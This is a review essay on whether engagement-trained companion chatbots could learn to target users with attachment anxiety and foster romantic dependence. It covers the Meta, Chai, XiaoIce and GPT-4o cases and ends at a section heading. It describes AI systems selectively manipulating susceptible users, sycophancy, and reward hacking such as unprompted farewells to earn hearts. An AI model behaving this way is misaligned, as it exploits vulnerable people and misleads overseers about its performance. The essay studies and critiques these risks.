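# Can a Learning System Exploit Psychological Traits to Induce Romantic Attachment, and How Would It Be Detected?

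## What a companion system is and what the question asks

A companion system is a chatbot that simulates an ongoing personal relationship with its user, such as a friendship, counselling or a romance. It may be an app built for this purpose or a general assistant that someone uses this way. Some users fall in love with these systems. Some developers also train chatbots partly on users' reactions, such as whether they give a thumbs-up, send another message or return the next day. The question is whether a system trained this way could learn which users form attachments easily and adapt its behaviour to make them attached to it, and whether an outsider could detect this.

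There is some evidence for each step of such a process, but no study published by November 2026 appears to show the whole process in a product that people use. In experiments with simulated users, models learned to single out a susceptible minority. In trials with real people, chatbots that invite a personal bond raised measures of attachment. There are also early signs that deployed chatbots answer some kinds of user differently from others.

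### Companion apps and general assistants

*Me Myself and AI* (Autonomy Institute, 2025) describes AI companions as digital personas that simulate social relationships through continuing, personalised interaction. Unlike a helpdesk bot, which answers a question and stops, a companion builds rapport over time, often with a human-like avatar, an adjustable personality and a long-term memory. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) adds that companions reply empathetically rather than neutrally and have no particular task to finish. Replika, one of the best-known apps, displays an animated character in a room that the user can decorate. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) observes that Replika's diary and memory features make the character seem active even when the app is closed. The same paper cites a count of 16 active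 companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025.

Purpose-built apps, however, account for the smaller part of AI companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial. Among those who had turned to AI for company or emotional support, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. People can also form romantic relationships with general-purpose assistants. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot in early adulthood. For six of them, the chatbot was ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek.

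### Training, reward and policy

All these products run on a language model, a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing until it predicts the next word well. It can then continue a love letter as readily as a repair manual, so developers train it again on judgements of its replies. Paid annotators usually supply those judgements. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that interest in using ordinary users' reactions is growing, because these cost nothing, arrive continuously and could help fit replies to each person.

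What a model can learn from training depends on who judges its replies. A model ordinarily has no information about the annotator who will grade a reply, so training can favour only what pleases annotators on average. When users are the judges, their messages give the model a good deal of information about them, so it can learn to give different kinds of user the replies that please them.

Two terms recur in any account of this second training. A *reward* is the number that a reply earns. It may come directly from a user's click, or from a *reward model*, a separate model that developers train to predict how good a reply is or how a user will react to it. A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses a reply given the conversation so far. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of reply *a* in situation *s*. In one common form,

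π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward that the system can expect in the long run after giving reply *a* in situation *s*. Replies with a higher expected reward get a higher probability, but the others do not vanish. Training adjusts the policy so that rewarded replies become more common.

Suppose a companion answers "good night" with a plain good night nine times in ten and with a plea to stay one time in ten, and the developer counts every further message as reward. If pleas draw more messages, training will make them more frequent. If pleas draw more messages only from people who have written about being abandoned, and annoy everybody else, the policy with the highest reward pleads with those people and says a plain good night to the rest. Williams and colleagues liken the outcome to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs set off, except that no attacker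 planted it. A system can therefore target susceptible users without any desire of its own and without a designer's plan, so the absence of a plan in a company's documents would not settle whether targeting occurs.

### Attachment and its neighbours

Attachment theory began with infants, and the psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that stress or discomfort activates an innate system that moves humans to seek a protective figure. In 1987 the psychologists Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended the theory to adult romantic love. De Freitas lists four markers by which psychologists recognise an attachment bond. The person tries to stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), suffers when the figure is absent or lost (separation distress), turns to the figure for comfort when upset (safe haven), and gets enough security from the relationship to explore and act independently (secure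 base). He argues that users of AI companions display all four, though he concedes that the evidence for secure base is the most tentative.

*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes two dimensions that psychologists commonly use to measure attachment in adults. People high in *attachment anxiety* fear rejection and seek intimacy intensely, while those high in *attachment avoidance* prefer distance and find intimacy uncomfortable. People low in both count as securely attached. Anxiety is the dimension most obviously relevant to companion systems, since someone who keeps coming back for reassurance also keeps sending messages, and a developer who measures success by message count would see that as a good result.

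Some of this anxiety may come from the product rather than from the user's existing traits. De Freitas notes that inconsistent responses from an attachment figure can produce anxious, reassurance-seeking behaviour, and suggests that abrupt app updates could do the same. A researcher who measures anxiety only after months of use could therefore mistake an effect of the product for a cause of the bond.

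Romantic attachment differs from liking a product. Psychologists separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, and the two diverged over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Attachment also differs from habit, since a person may open an assistant every morning and feel little if a rival replaces it. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users rated their companion as closer than every human relationship except a family member, while ChatGPT users, asked similar questions, ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. In another survey, Replika users expected to be about as disappointed at losing the companion as at losing other favourite things, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. These were active users imagining a loss, so the results describe people who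 had stayed with the app. The results also concern attachment in general, because scales of closeness and mourning do not measure romantic feeling.

The last related concept is the *parasocial* bond, a one-sided attachment to a celebrity or a fictional character. Kirk and colleagues apply the word to relationships with AI, and it fits in one respect, because only the user is known to have feelings at stake. But unlike a film star, a companion system replies, and each message depends on what the user has just written. This responsiveness may strengthen the bond. It also makes it possible to target individual users, which a broadcast can't do because it is the same for every viewer.

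### How many people

Estimates of how many people use AI in these ways run from a few per cent to more than 70%, and much of the spread comes from differences in who was surveyed and which uses were counted. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Elon University, 2026) gives a figure for US adults online. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) describes the method behind the more detailed answers. In May 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey across 16 countries. Rauh and colleagues cite Common Sense Media's figures for American teenagers, and Chen and Hiniker cite two surveys that asked about romance. *Anthropic President Says This Is 'a Terrible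 Use of AI.'* (Shibu, 2026) repeats a widely quoted number from Vantage Point, a counselling firm.

| Who answered | What counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who use the internet | "Significant emotional or social interactions" with a language model | 27% | Elon University |
| 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census | AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) | Kirk and colleagues |
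| Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | AI as a companion | 33% | Gault |
| 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17 | Any use of an AI companion, ever | 72% (52% regularly) | Rauh and colleagues |
| The same teenagers | Social or relationship uses, from conversation practice to romance | 33% | Rauh and colleagues |
| US high-school students | "They or someone they knew" had had a romantic relationship with an AI | About 20% | Chen and Hiniker |
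| US adults aged 18–30 who were dating, engaged or married | Regular interaction with a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner | 15% | Chen and Hiniker |
| 1,012 US adults | At least one "intimate or romantic" relationship with AI | 28% | Shibu |

None of these figures is a reliable count of people in love with a chatbot. The 27% covers more than romance, since *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* lists entertainment and relationship advice alongside romantic conversations. Within that group, 31% considered the chatbot a friend, 37% agreed that they would feel a personal loss without it, and 9% had used AI for sexual conversation or role-play, according to Asharq Al-Awsat in *ازدياد شعبية «رفقاء الذكاء الاصطناعي» في أميركا*. That 9% is between 2 and 3% of online adults, far below Vantage Point's 28%, although sexual role-play and romance can each occur without the other.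 Respondents may also use "intimate" to describe a conversation in which they confided in a chatbot. The figure for high-school students can't be read as a count of students with AI partners, because one such student may lead a dozen friends to answer yes.

The Gallup respondents who used AI for company reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to use chatbots, whether the chatbots affected their social lives, or whether something else caused both.

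### Five claims

To say that a learning system exploits psychological traits to induce romantic attachment is to make five claims at once:

1. The system uses tactics that foster attachment.
2. It uses them differently with users who differ in some trait.
3. It learned that difference from feedback.
4. The tactics cause attachment.
5. The influence is manipulative.

A chatbot might foster attachment without targeting anyone, for example by making the same declarations of love to every user, many of whom become attached. Another might adapt closely to anxious users without having any effect on them.

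Transcripts and users' accounts can show that a system uses attachment-fostering tactics. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed the user, called the relationship irreplaceable and made affection conditional on the user's investment. Participants felt pressure to reassure the companion and to stay. Their accounts do not establish how often these tactics occur, or whether a less anxious person would have received the same messages.

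Evidence of targeting requires a comparison between users of the same system. The nearest example in deployed products is *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers sorted users' messages into five states, such as distress or a request for help, and chatbots' replies into seven types, then estimated how likely each system was to give each type of reply in each state. The systems did not share a pattern. When users asked for help, GPT-4.1 gave those with a strong prior bond to their companion more expressions of care (by 10 percentage points) and less advice (by 19) than those with a weak one. On Replika, strongly bonded users in distress over outside events received 28 points more advice than weakly bonded users. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and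 under their strictest statistical correction, only differences linked to the topic of conversation remained significant, not those linked to a user's bond or psychological risk. They did not study romance.

Even a solid difference in how a system replies to different users would not show what caused it. A designer may have instructed the model to comfort distressed people, the model may be imitating how people in its original training text reply to someone who is frightened, or the user may have asked for tenderness. To show that feedback produced the difference, a researcher needs the model from before and after training, or control over the feedback. Chu and colleagues had neither, and they state that their method cannot recover a platform's training objective. Williams and colleagues controlled the feedback. When as few as 2% of their simulated users rewarded harmful replies, training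 produced a model that gave such replies selectively to those users. However, the simulated conversations resembled therapy sessions, and no real person took part.

Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots, as Kirk and colleagues did, can test whether the tactics cause attachment. Without random assignment, lonely and anxious people may choose the warmer product. But an average effect of warmth across all participants is not evidence of targeting, because a system that treats everyone alike could also produce it.

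Unlike the other charges, manipulation can't be decided by measurement without a standard of acceptable influence. De Freitas holds that attachment to a companion can be beneficial, but objects to features that exploit it, such as simulated distress when the user tries to leave. The people Chen and Hiniker interviewed reported better wellbeing and new social skills, but also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit. Extra reassurance for an anxious user could be good care or exploitation, and the transcript might read the same either way.

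## How users' reactions become a training signal

A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions stores conversations, picks out a reaction in each, such as a heart or a further message, and trains a reward model to predict that reaction. It then uses the reward model's scores either to retrain the chatbot or to filter its replies without retraining it. In an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a random sample of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. If the measured behaviour improves, the company releases the new version and uses the conversations that follow as data for the next round.

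Microsoft, Chai, Meta and OpenAI have each published an account of at least part of this loop. The accounts are self-reports, but they are unusually direct evidence of what companies have trained real products to do.

### From a reaction to a score

The developer must first choose which reaction to count. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, considers several candidates, from a thumbs-up to the mood of the user's next message. The researchers wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term use.

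The reward model then learns to predict whether the reaction will occur. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a later Meta paper, give the loss function, a measure of how far a prediction lies from what happened. This one is called binary cross-entropy:

L = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)], with p = σ(u(x, y)).

Here x is the conversation so far, together with any instructions to the chatbot, y is the reply, and s is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. The model computes a raw score u(x, y), and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into p, the predicted probability of a reaction. Suppose the model gave a reply a 20% chance of getting a heart, and the user put a heart on it. The loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. If the model had given it an 80% chance, the loss would have been about 0.22. Training lowers the average loss over many logged replies, so the model learns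 to give high scores to replies similar to those that got hearts.

Because x contains the user's messages, the same reply can score well in one conversation and badly in another. Han and colleagues gave their reward model up to ten turns of conversation history, which can contain the information about a user needed to target them.

Reactions from users are harder to interpret than judgements from annotators. An annotator usually compares two replies to the same message, so the preference must come from some difference between the replies. A user sees only one reply, and may give it a heart more because of a good mood than because of anything the chatbot wrote. To measure the effect of losing the comparison, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired judgements, discarded one reply from each pair at random and trained on the rest. Accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 3%.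 But annotators had judged every reply in that set, whereas users of a live product choose whether to react. A reward model could learn the tastes of the users who do and apply them to everyone.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N selection*. The chatbot drafts N replies, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring draft.

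The companion described earlier answers one "good night" in ten with a plea to stay. Suppose it writes four drafts, one of them a plea, and a reward model scores each on how likely the user is to write again. The three plain good nights score 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25 and the plea scores 0.60, so the user receives the plea. If pleas always score highest, the user will get one whenever any of the four drafts contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With sixteen drafts, the probability rises to 81%. The underlying chatbot has not changed, so an inspector who tested it without the reward model choosing among drafts would still find pleas one time in ten.

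Developers can also use the procedure during training, as both Meta projects did. They retrain the chatbot on the winning drafts, which makes its first drafts more likely to resemble them.

### XiaoIce and Chai

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014, and it later reached more than 660 million users. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that it was designed primarily to be a companion with which users form long-term emotional connections. They model chat as a Markov decision process, a mathematical framework in which an agent observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a reward and then faces a new situation. They set out to maximise the expected number of conversation turns per session, which averaged 23 for XiaoIce.

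In practice, people did much of the optimising. Microsoft's designers used A/B tests to decide whether a new component was an improvement. The program that ranked candidate replies learned from human judges' grades for engagement, which were lowest for replies likely to end the conversation and highest for replies likely to drive it on. For comments on users' photographs, Microsoft instead calculated the grades from its logs, based on how often users followed up a comment.

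Zhou and colleagues recognised that a chatbot could inflate the number of turns per session. A bland question such as "what do you mean?" can prolong a session, but few people return to a chatbot that keeps asking it, so they averaged turns per session over one to six months. They also found that this number can stay about the same while use grows sharply. When they tested a module that detects users' emotions and matches replies to them, turns per session did not change significantly, but active users on Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The growth may have had other causes as well.

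In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained reward models for Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They took most of their labels from what users did. They counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it, and as unengaging if it came at the very end of a conversation. Another label recorded whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply. They trained the models on millions of these examples and used them to choose the best of four draft replies.

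The paper's summary claims conversations up to 70% longer and an increase of more than 30% in retention, the share of users still active after a given time, here thirty days. The largest increase in length in the body of the paper is about 54%, and part of that came from a better underlying chatbot. The retention figure comes from a separate experiment, in which Chai assigned new users to a chatbot with no reward model or with one of three:

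| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. Replies that users did not reject seem to have brought them back more than replies that kept them typing. A system trained for long sessions may behave differently from one trained for return visits, so "engagement" is too vague a description of what a company optimises.

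The number of drafts was also a commercial decision. Sixteen drafts instead of four made conversations nearly 14% longer, but Irvine and colleagues stayed with four because each extra draft takes computing time and users dislike waiting. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues went beyond filtering and retrained the model. Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Hearts clustered in areas including "AI bonding", recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-ups because hearts were more strongly linked to retention. When the share of a user's first-day replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second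 week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like an assistant may both reward it and return to it.

With so few hearts, a reward model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The team therefore built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had hearts. Given pairs of replies from later conversations, one with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. Meta had also measured changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests of ten earlier chatbots, and the model's average scores for those chatbots correlated with these changes at 0.95. Meta could therefore estimate, before releasing a new version, whether users would give it more hearts.

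The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety reward models, which reflected expert annotators' judgements and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
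|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase on so small a base means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to almost 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

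Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose, and both retrained versions broke safety rules slightly more often than the baseline. The paper's introduction therefore somewhat overstates the results when it describes helpfulness and safety as maintained. Earning hearts conflicts with these goals partly because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right, so a model that predicts hearts gives some proper refusals low scores.

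Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. One reply that the reward model scored highly ended with "know you're loved".

The aggressive version also began to say goodbye for no reason. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a chat. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, and it did much the same after the next two messages. Han and colleagues summarise the habit as "Bye! Sending Love!" and classify it as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score should measure. When the score comes from users, it is also *feedback gaming*, which means getting good user signals in ways that do not serve the user.

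Both versions trained on hearts tended to close conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas people usually fear that a companion will keep them talking. Training on conversation length would not have rewarded ending conversations. To predict how a companion is likely to go wrong, an outsider therefore needs to know which user reaction its developer counted.

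Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play and character interactions, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Even though this was a general assistant, training on hearts had the largest effect where people used it most like a companion.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* concerns a product closer to a companion app, in which people create and share AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues state that their goal was to increase engagement. They built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight later versions raised engagement.

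Engagement was measured in two ways. *Breadth* is the share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over all users. *Depth* is the total engagement per person, counting only people who engaged at least once. The best gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. Depth can mislead on its own, because a version that drove away casual users would raise the average among the remaining users even if none of them talked more. That is unlikely to explain the strongest results, since breadth rose too. Version 11, for instance, gained 18.2% in depth and 4.5% in breadth.

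The main reward came from trained annotators, not users. The annotators compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The team also built models of five user signals: continuing within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It judged these too easy to game for direct use in reinforcement learning, the stage at which the chatbot responds to prompts and is adjusted according to its scores. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common, which explains the "bye" failure. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to clarifying questions, so a model of thumbs-ups scored wordy answers above useful questions.

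Users' reactions still shaped the product. The team predicted whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions as additional scores when selecting replies for the training set. It also tested each new version by its effect on users' engagement. Using annotators gave the company more control over the training data, but because they rated replies for how engaging they were, their ratings were no safeguard against the chatbot becoming too engaging.

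Version 12 was the failure, with breadth almost unchanged at +0.05% and depth down 2.9%. The team used reward models to compare each version's replies with those of its predecessor. A reward model built on user traffic scored version 12 higher in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65%, while one built on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had overfitted, meaning that it had learned to score well on the reward model in ways that did not carry over to real users. It also used too many emojis. Afterwards, the team treated it as a warning if a reward model scored a new version higher in more than 65% of comparisons.

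Meta noticed this problem because engagement fell. A version that raised engagement by making anxious users afraid to leave would have looked like a success in the same test, and other checks would have had to catch it. Nie and colleagues describe safety classifiers and adversarial testing before each release. They also list measures of the chatbot's responses, such as tone, formatting, refusals and how well it follows instructions, but none measures users' dependence on the chatbot.

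### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A release can pass its tests on users and still be a mistake, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

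The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this reward, together with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI does not report a comparison like Meta's, with different weights on the same signal, so its account does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

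Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

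OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also planned a voluntary early-testing phase. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This change could help with flattery that users enjoy at first and tire of later, but it would help less with attachment if the company measured satisfaction by retention, which attachment also raises.

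### Romance and user traits

The companies describe training or selecting their systems for emotional reactions, long conversations and return visits. None of these goals is romance, but training could favour it if romantic replies produced the reactions that the developer counts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. In logs from a group that included very heavy users, a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already deeply involved may both declare love and write more. A reward model fitted to such logs would not separate these explanations and could score romantic replies highly even if they had not caused anyone to stay.

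Meta's data included romantic conversations. When the *CharacterFlywheel* team selected training prompts on which its chatbot seemed to do worst, role-play and romantic prompts were overrepresented by a factor of four, because the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations. The team treated this as a statistical fault and changed how it selected prompts. It also found that the balance of positive and negative reactions differed so much between categories, such as romantic role-play and image requests, that a reward model could score a reply by recognising its category instead of judging its quality. This shortcut makes no difference when every draft continues the same romantic scene, but if romance drew better reactions, it would favour a draft that turned an ordinary chat romantic. The team does not report that this happened.

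There is even less evidence about users' traits. XiaoIce kept a profile of each known user, including age, gender, interests and personality, and used it to compose replies, so such personalisation is at least as old as the engagement metrics. But when Microsoft tested the module that used these profiles, it reported overall changes in conversation length and user numbers, not results by trait. Meta broke down hearts by type of conversation, but this doesn't separate types of people, since secure and anxious users alike may ask for relationship advice. Even the training method is unclear for Character.AI and Replika, whose design and methods Nie and colleagues call opaque.

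Meta's averages also don't show which users responded. The 280 extra hearts per million replies in Meta's aggressive version could have come from a slight change in everybody's behaviour or a large change in a few people's. Meta would have to break the results down by user to find out which.

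## Which traits matter and how a system can infer them

A system can identify susceptible users only if something it observes about them predicts how they will react. Surveys link several psychological traits to emotional reliance on chatbots, but most of these surveys questioned people only once, and few asked about romance. Language models can estimate personality from a conversation somewhat better than chance, but early attempts to recognise attachment style have barely done better than guessing the same answer for everyone.

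### Who becomes attached

Attachment anxiety is the most obvious candidate. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compared 168 users' answers to a standard attachment questionnaire with 19,930 messages from their ChatGPT histories. People high in anxiety depended on ChatGPT more and engaged with it more emotionally. People high in avoidance were less likely to trust it or to feel that it had made them more capable.

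*Attachment, Anthropomorphism and Usage Frequency in the context of Relational Dependence*, a student thesis from Dublin Business School, reports that anxious attachment predicted relational dependence among 149 frequent users of general-purpose chatbots (β = 0.24). If β is standardised, as is usual, someone one standard deviation above average in anxious attachment would score about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in dependence, with the other predictors held constant. Seeing the chatbot as human was a stronger predictor (β = 0.33).

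But seeing a chatbot as human may partly result from using it. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people rated a chatbot as more alive after several days of friendly conversation than after a period of journaling. The difference was a third of a standard deviation. They also rated it as slightly more humanlike, but that difference was not statistically significant.

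The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Surveys repeatedly link it to dependence on chatbots, but in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who were lonelier on the first day did not go on to see their chatbot as more human over the next three weeks. The rank correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Loneliness could still lead to attachment without making people see the chatbot as more human.

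Fantasy may matter more for romance. *Predicting Romantic Human-Chatbot Relationships* (Ebner and Szczuka, 2025) found that romantic fantasising was the strongest predictor of how close people felt to a partner, including a chatbot partner. Romantic fantasising is narrower than fantasy proneness, which is a general tendency to become absorbed in imagined events. The finding also does not show who starts such a relationship.

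The argument that recent loss makes people more susceptible is plausible but has little evidence behind it. De Freitas suggests that companions which appear to need care may appeal especially strongly to older people who have lost family or pets and have fewer others to look after. He suggests that adolescents may also be vulnerable, because their social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control. He tests neither idea, and the evidence on age is mixed. *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance* cites research that links young people's use of AI for company to loneliness, low social support and depression, but in a four-week trial with adults, older participants ended up more dependent on the chatbot. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes a US study of young adults in which no identifiable demographic group accounted for most romantic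 use. Age alone would therefore be a poor way for a system to identify susceptible users.

Many of these studies also measure something other than attachment. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Only three measured it as an emotional relationship, while the other five borrowed their framework from addiction. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China with a measure that covers loss of control over use, reliance on the AI to manage emotions, and less communication offline. Someone could score high on all of these without being in love, or score low while in a contented romance with a chatbot.

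### Why a correlation does not show susceptibility

Anxiety can lead people to use a companion chatbot, but using one can also cause anxiety, and an event such as a divorce could cause both. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with a survey that measures everything on the same day. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reaches this conclusion about the literature on loneliness, social anxiety, low self-esteem and attachment insecurity. The findings are consistent with people using chatbots to compensate for distress, but they do not show that the distress came first.

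Measuring traits before people use a chatbot helps separate existing traits from the effects of use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Older participants became more dependent on the chatbot. Participants who began with stronger attachment tendencies were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, but the paper lists no association between those tendencies and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Previous use of companion apps did predict dependence, which could reflect either a lasting susceptibility or a habit created by the apps. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation, not the participants' traits, and they describe these results as exploratory.

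Even a trait that comes first may predict attachment without making anyone more responsive to a chatbot's tactics. A simple model separates the two possibilities:

Y = a + bT + cX + dTX.

Y is the user's attachment, X is the user's anxiety, and T is 1 if the chatbot uses a tactic, such as pleading with users to stay, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient c measures how much more attached anxious users become with or without the tactic, and d measures how much more the tactic works on them than on others. Surveys mostly estimate something like c. A system gains from targeting anxious users only if d is above zero. To estimate d, researchers must measure anxiety first and then randomly assign the tactic.

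Fang and colleagues made one such comparison, using early dependence on the chatbot instead of anxiety. They gave some participants a voice designed to be emotionally engaging and others plain text. Among people whose dependence was already high, those with the engaging voice ended the trial less dependent than those with text. This counts against the fear that warmer designs increase dependence most in the users who are already most dependent. However, the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so their measure may partly reflect a bond that had begun to form, as well as a disposition to form one.

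Psychologists distinguish traits, such as attachment anxiety or extraversion, which usually change slowly, from states, such as grief or a bad couple of weeks. The distinction matters to an auditor reconstructing why a system treated someone as it did, since a questionnaire given in June may miss the grief that person felt in March. It matters less in training, because if messages about a recent funeral predict that a user will welcome declarations of love that night, the system can learn to exploit this without estimating the user's lasting character.

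### What a companion learns about its users

Some products ask users about themselves directly. Rauh and colleagues, who examined five companion apps, report that Replika begins with a long survey about the user's desires and mental health. Nomi has users describe the companion they want in their own words. A request for a partner who "never gets tired of me" would reveal something about the user even if the app didn't ask about loneliness.

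Memory carries such information from one conversation to the next. In a typical design, the app saves short notes on what the user has said, searches them when a new message arrives, and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. A note such as "afraid her boyfriend will leave" could affect a reply weeks later. The reward model can also use the notes if the developer includes them in its input. Memory makes targeting easier, but it does not guarantee a stronger bond, and the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues found no effect of chat memory.

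Companion apps can also encourage users to disclose the information that the apps store. Rauh and colleagues found that entries in a Replika character's diary seemed designed to prompt particular topics and more personal disclosure. They also found that the terms of Linky and Nomi allowed the companies to use data for "any purpose", and that the apps' policies left it unclear whether conversations could serve as training data. Companies can therefore collect this information, but these findings do not establish that any of them uses it to adjust a character's affection.

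Users reveal more through how they use a product. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) used chat logs donated by 766 people who also completed a questionnaire on depression. The researchers extracted the local time of each conversation, its length, and how often the user wrote words such as "I" or absolute terms such as "always". They also trained a statistical model to predict depression scores from language alone. A company that runs a chatbot already has chat logs for every user, and can also see how quickly each person answers and how soon they return.

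These patterns are ambiguous. Someone who writes at 3 a.m. every night may be lonely, or may be a nurse on the night shift. A company's records contain more than its chatbot receives. The language model receives the time, or the delay since the last message, only if the developer includes it in the model's input. Even if the developer doesn't, a separate program could use those data to decide when to send a notification or which character to recommend.

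### How accurately models read personality

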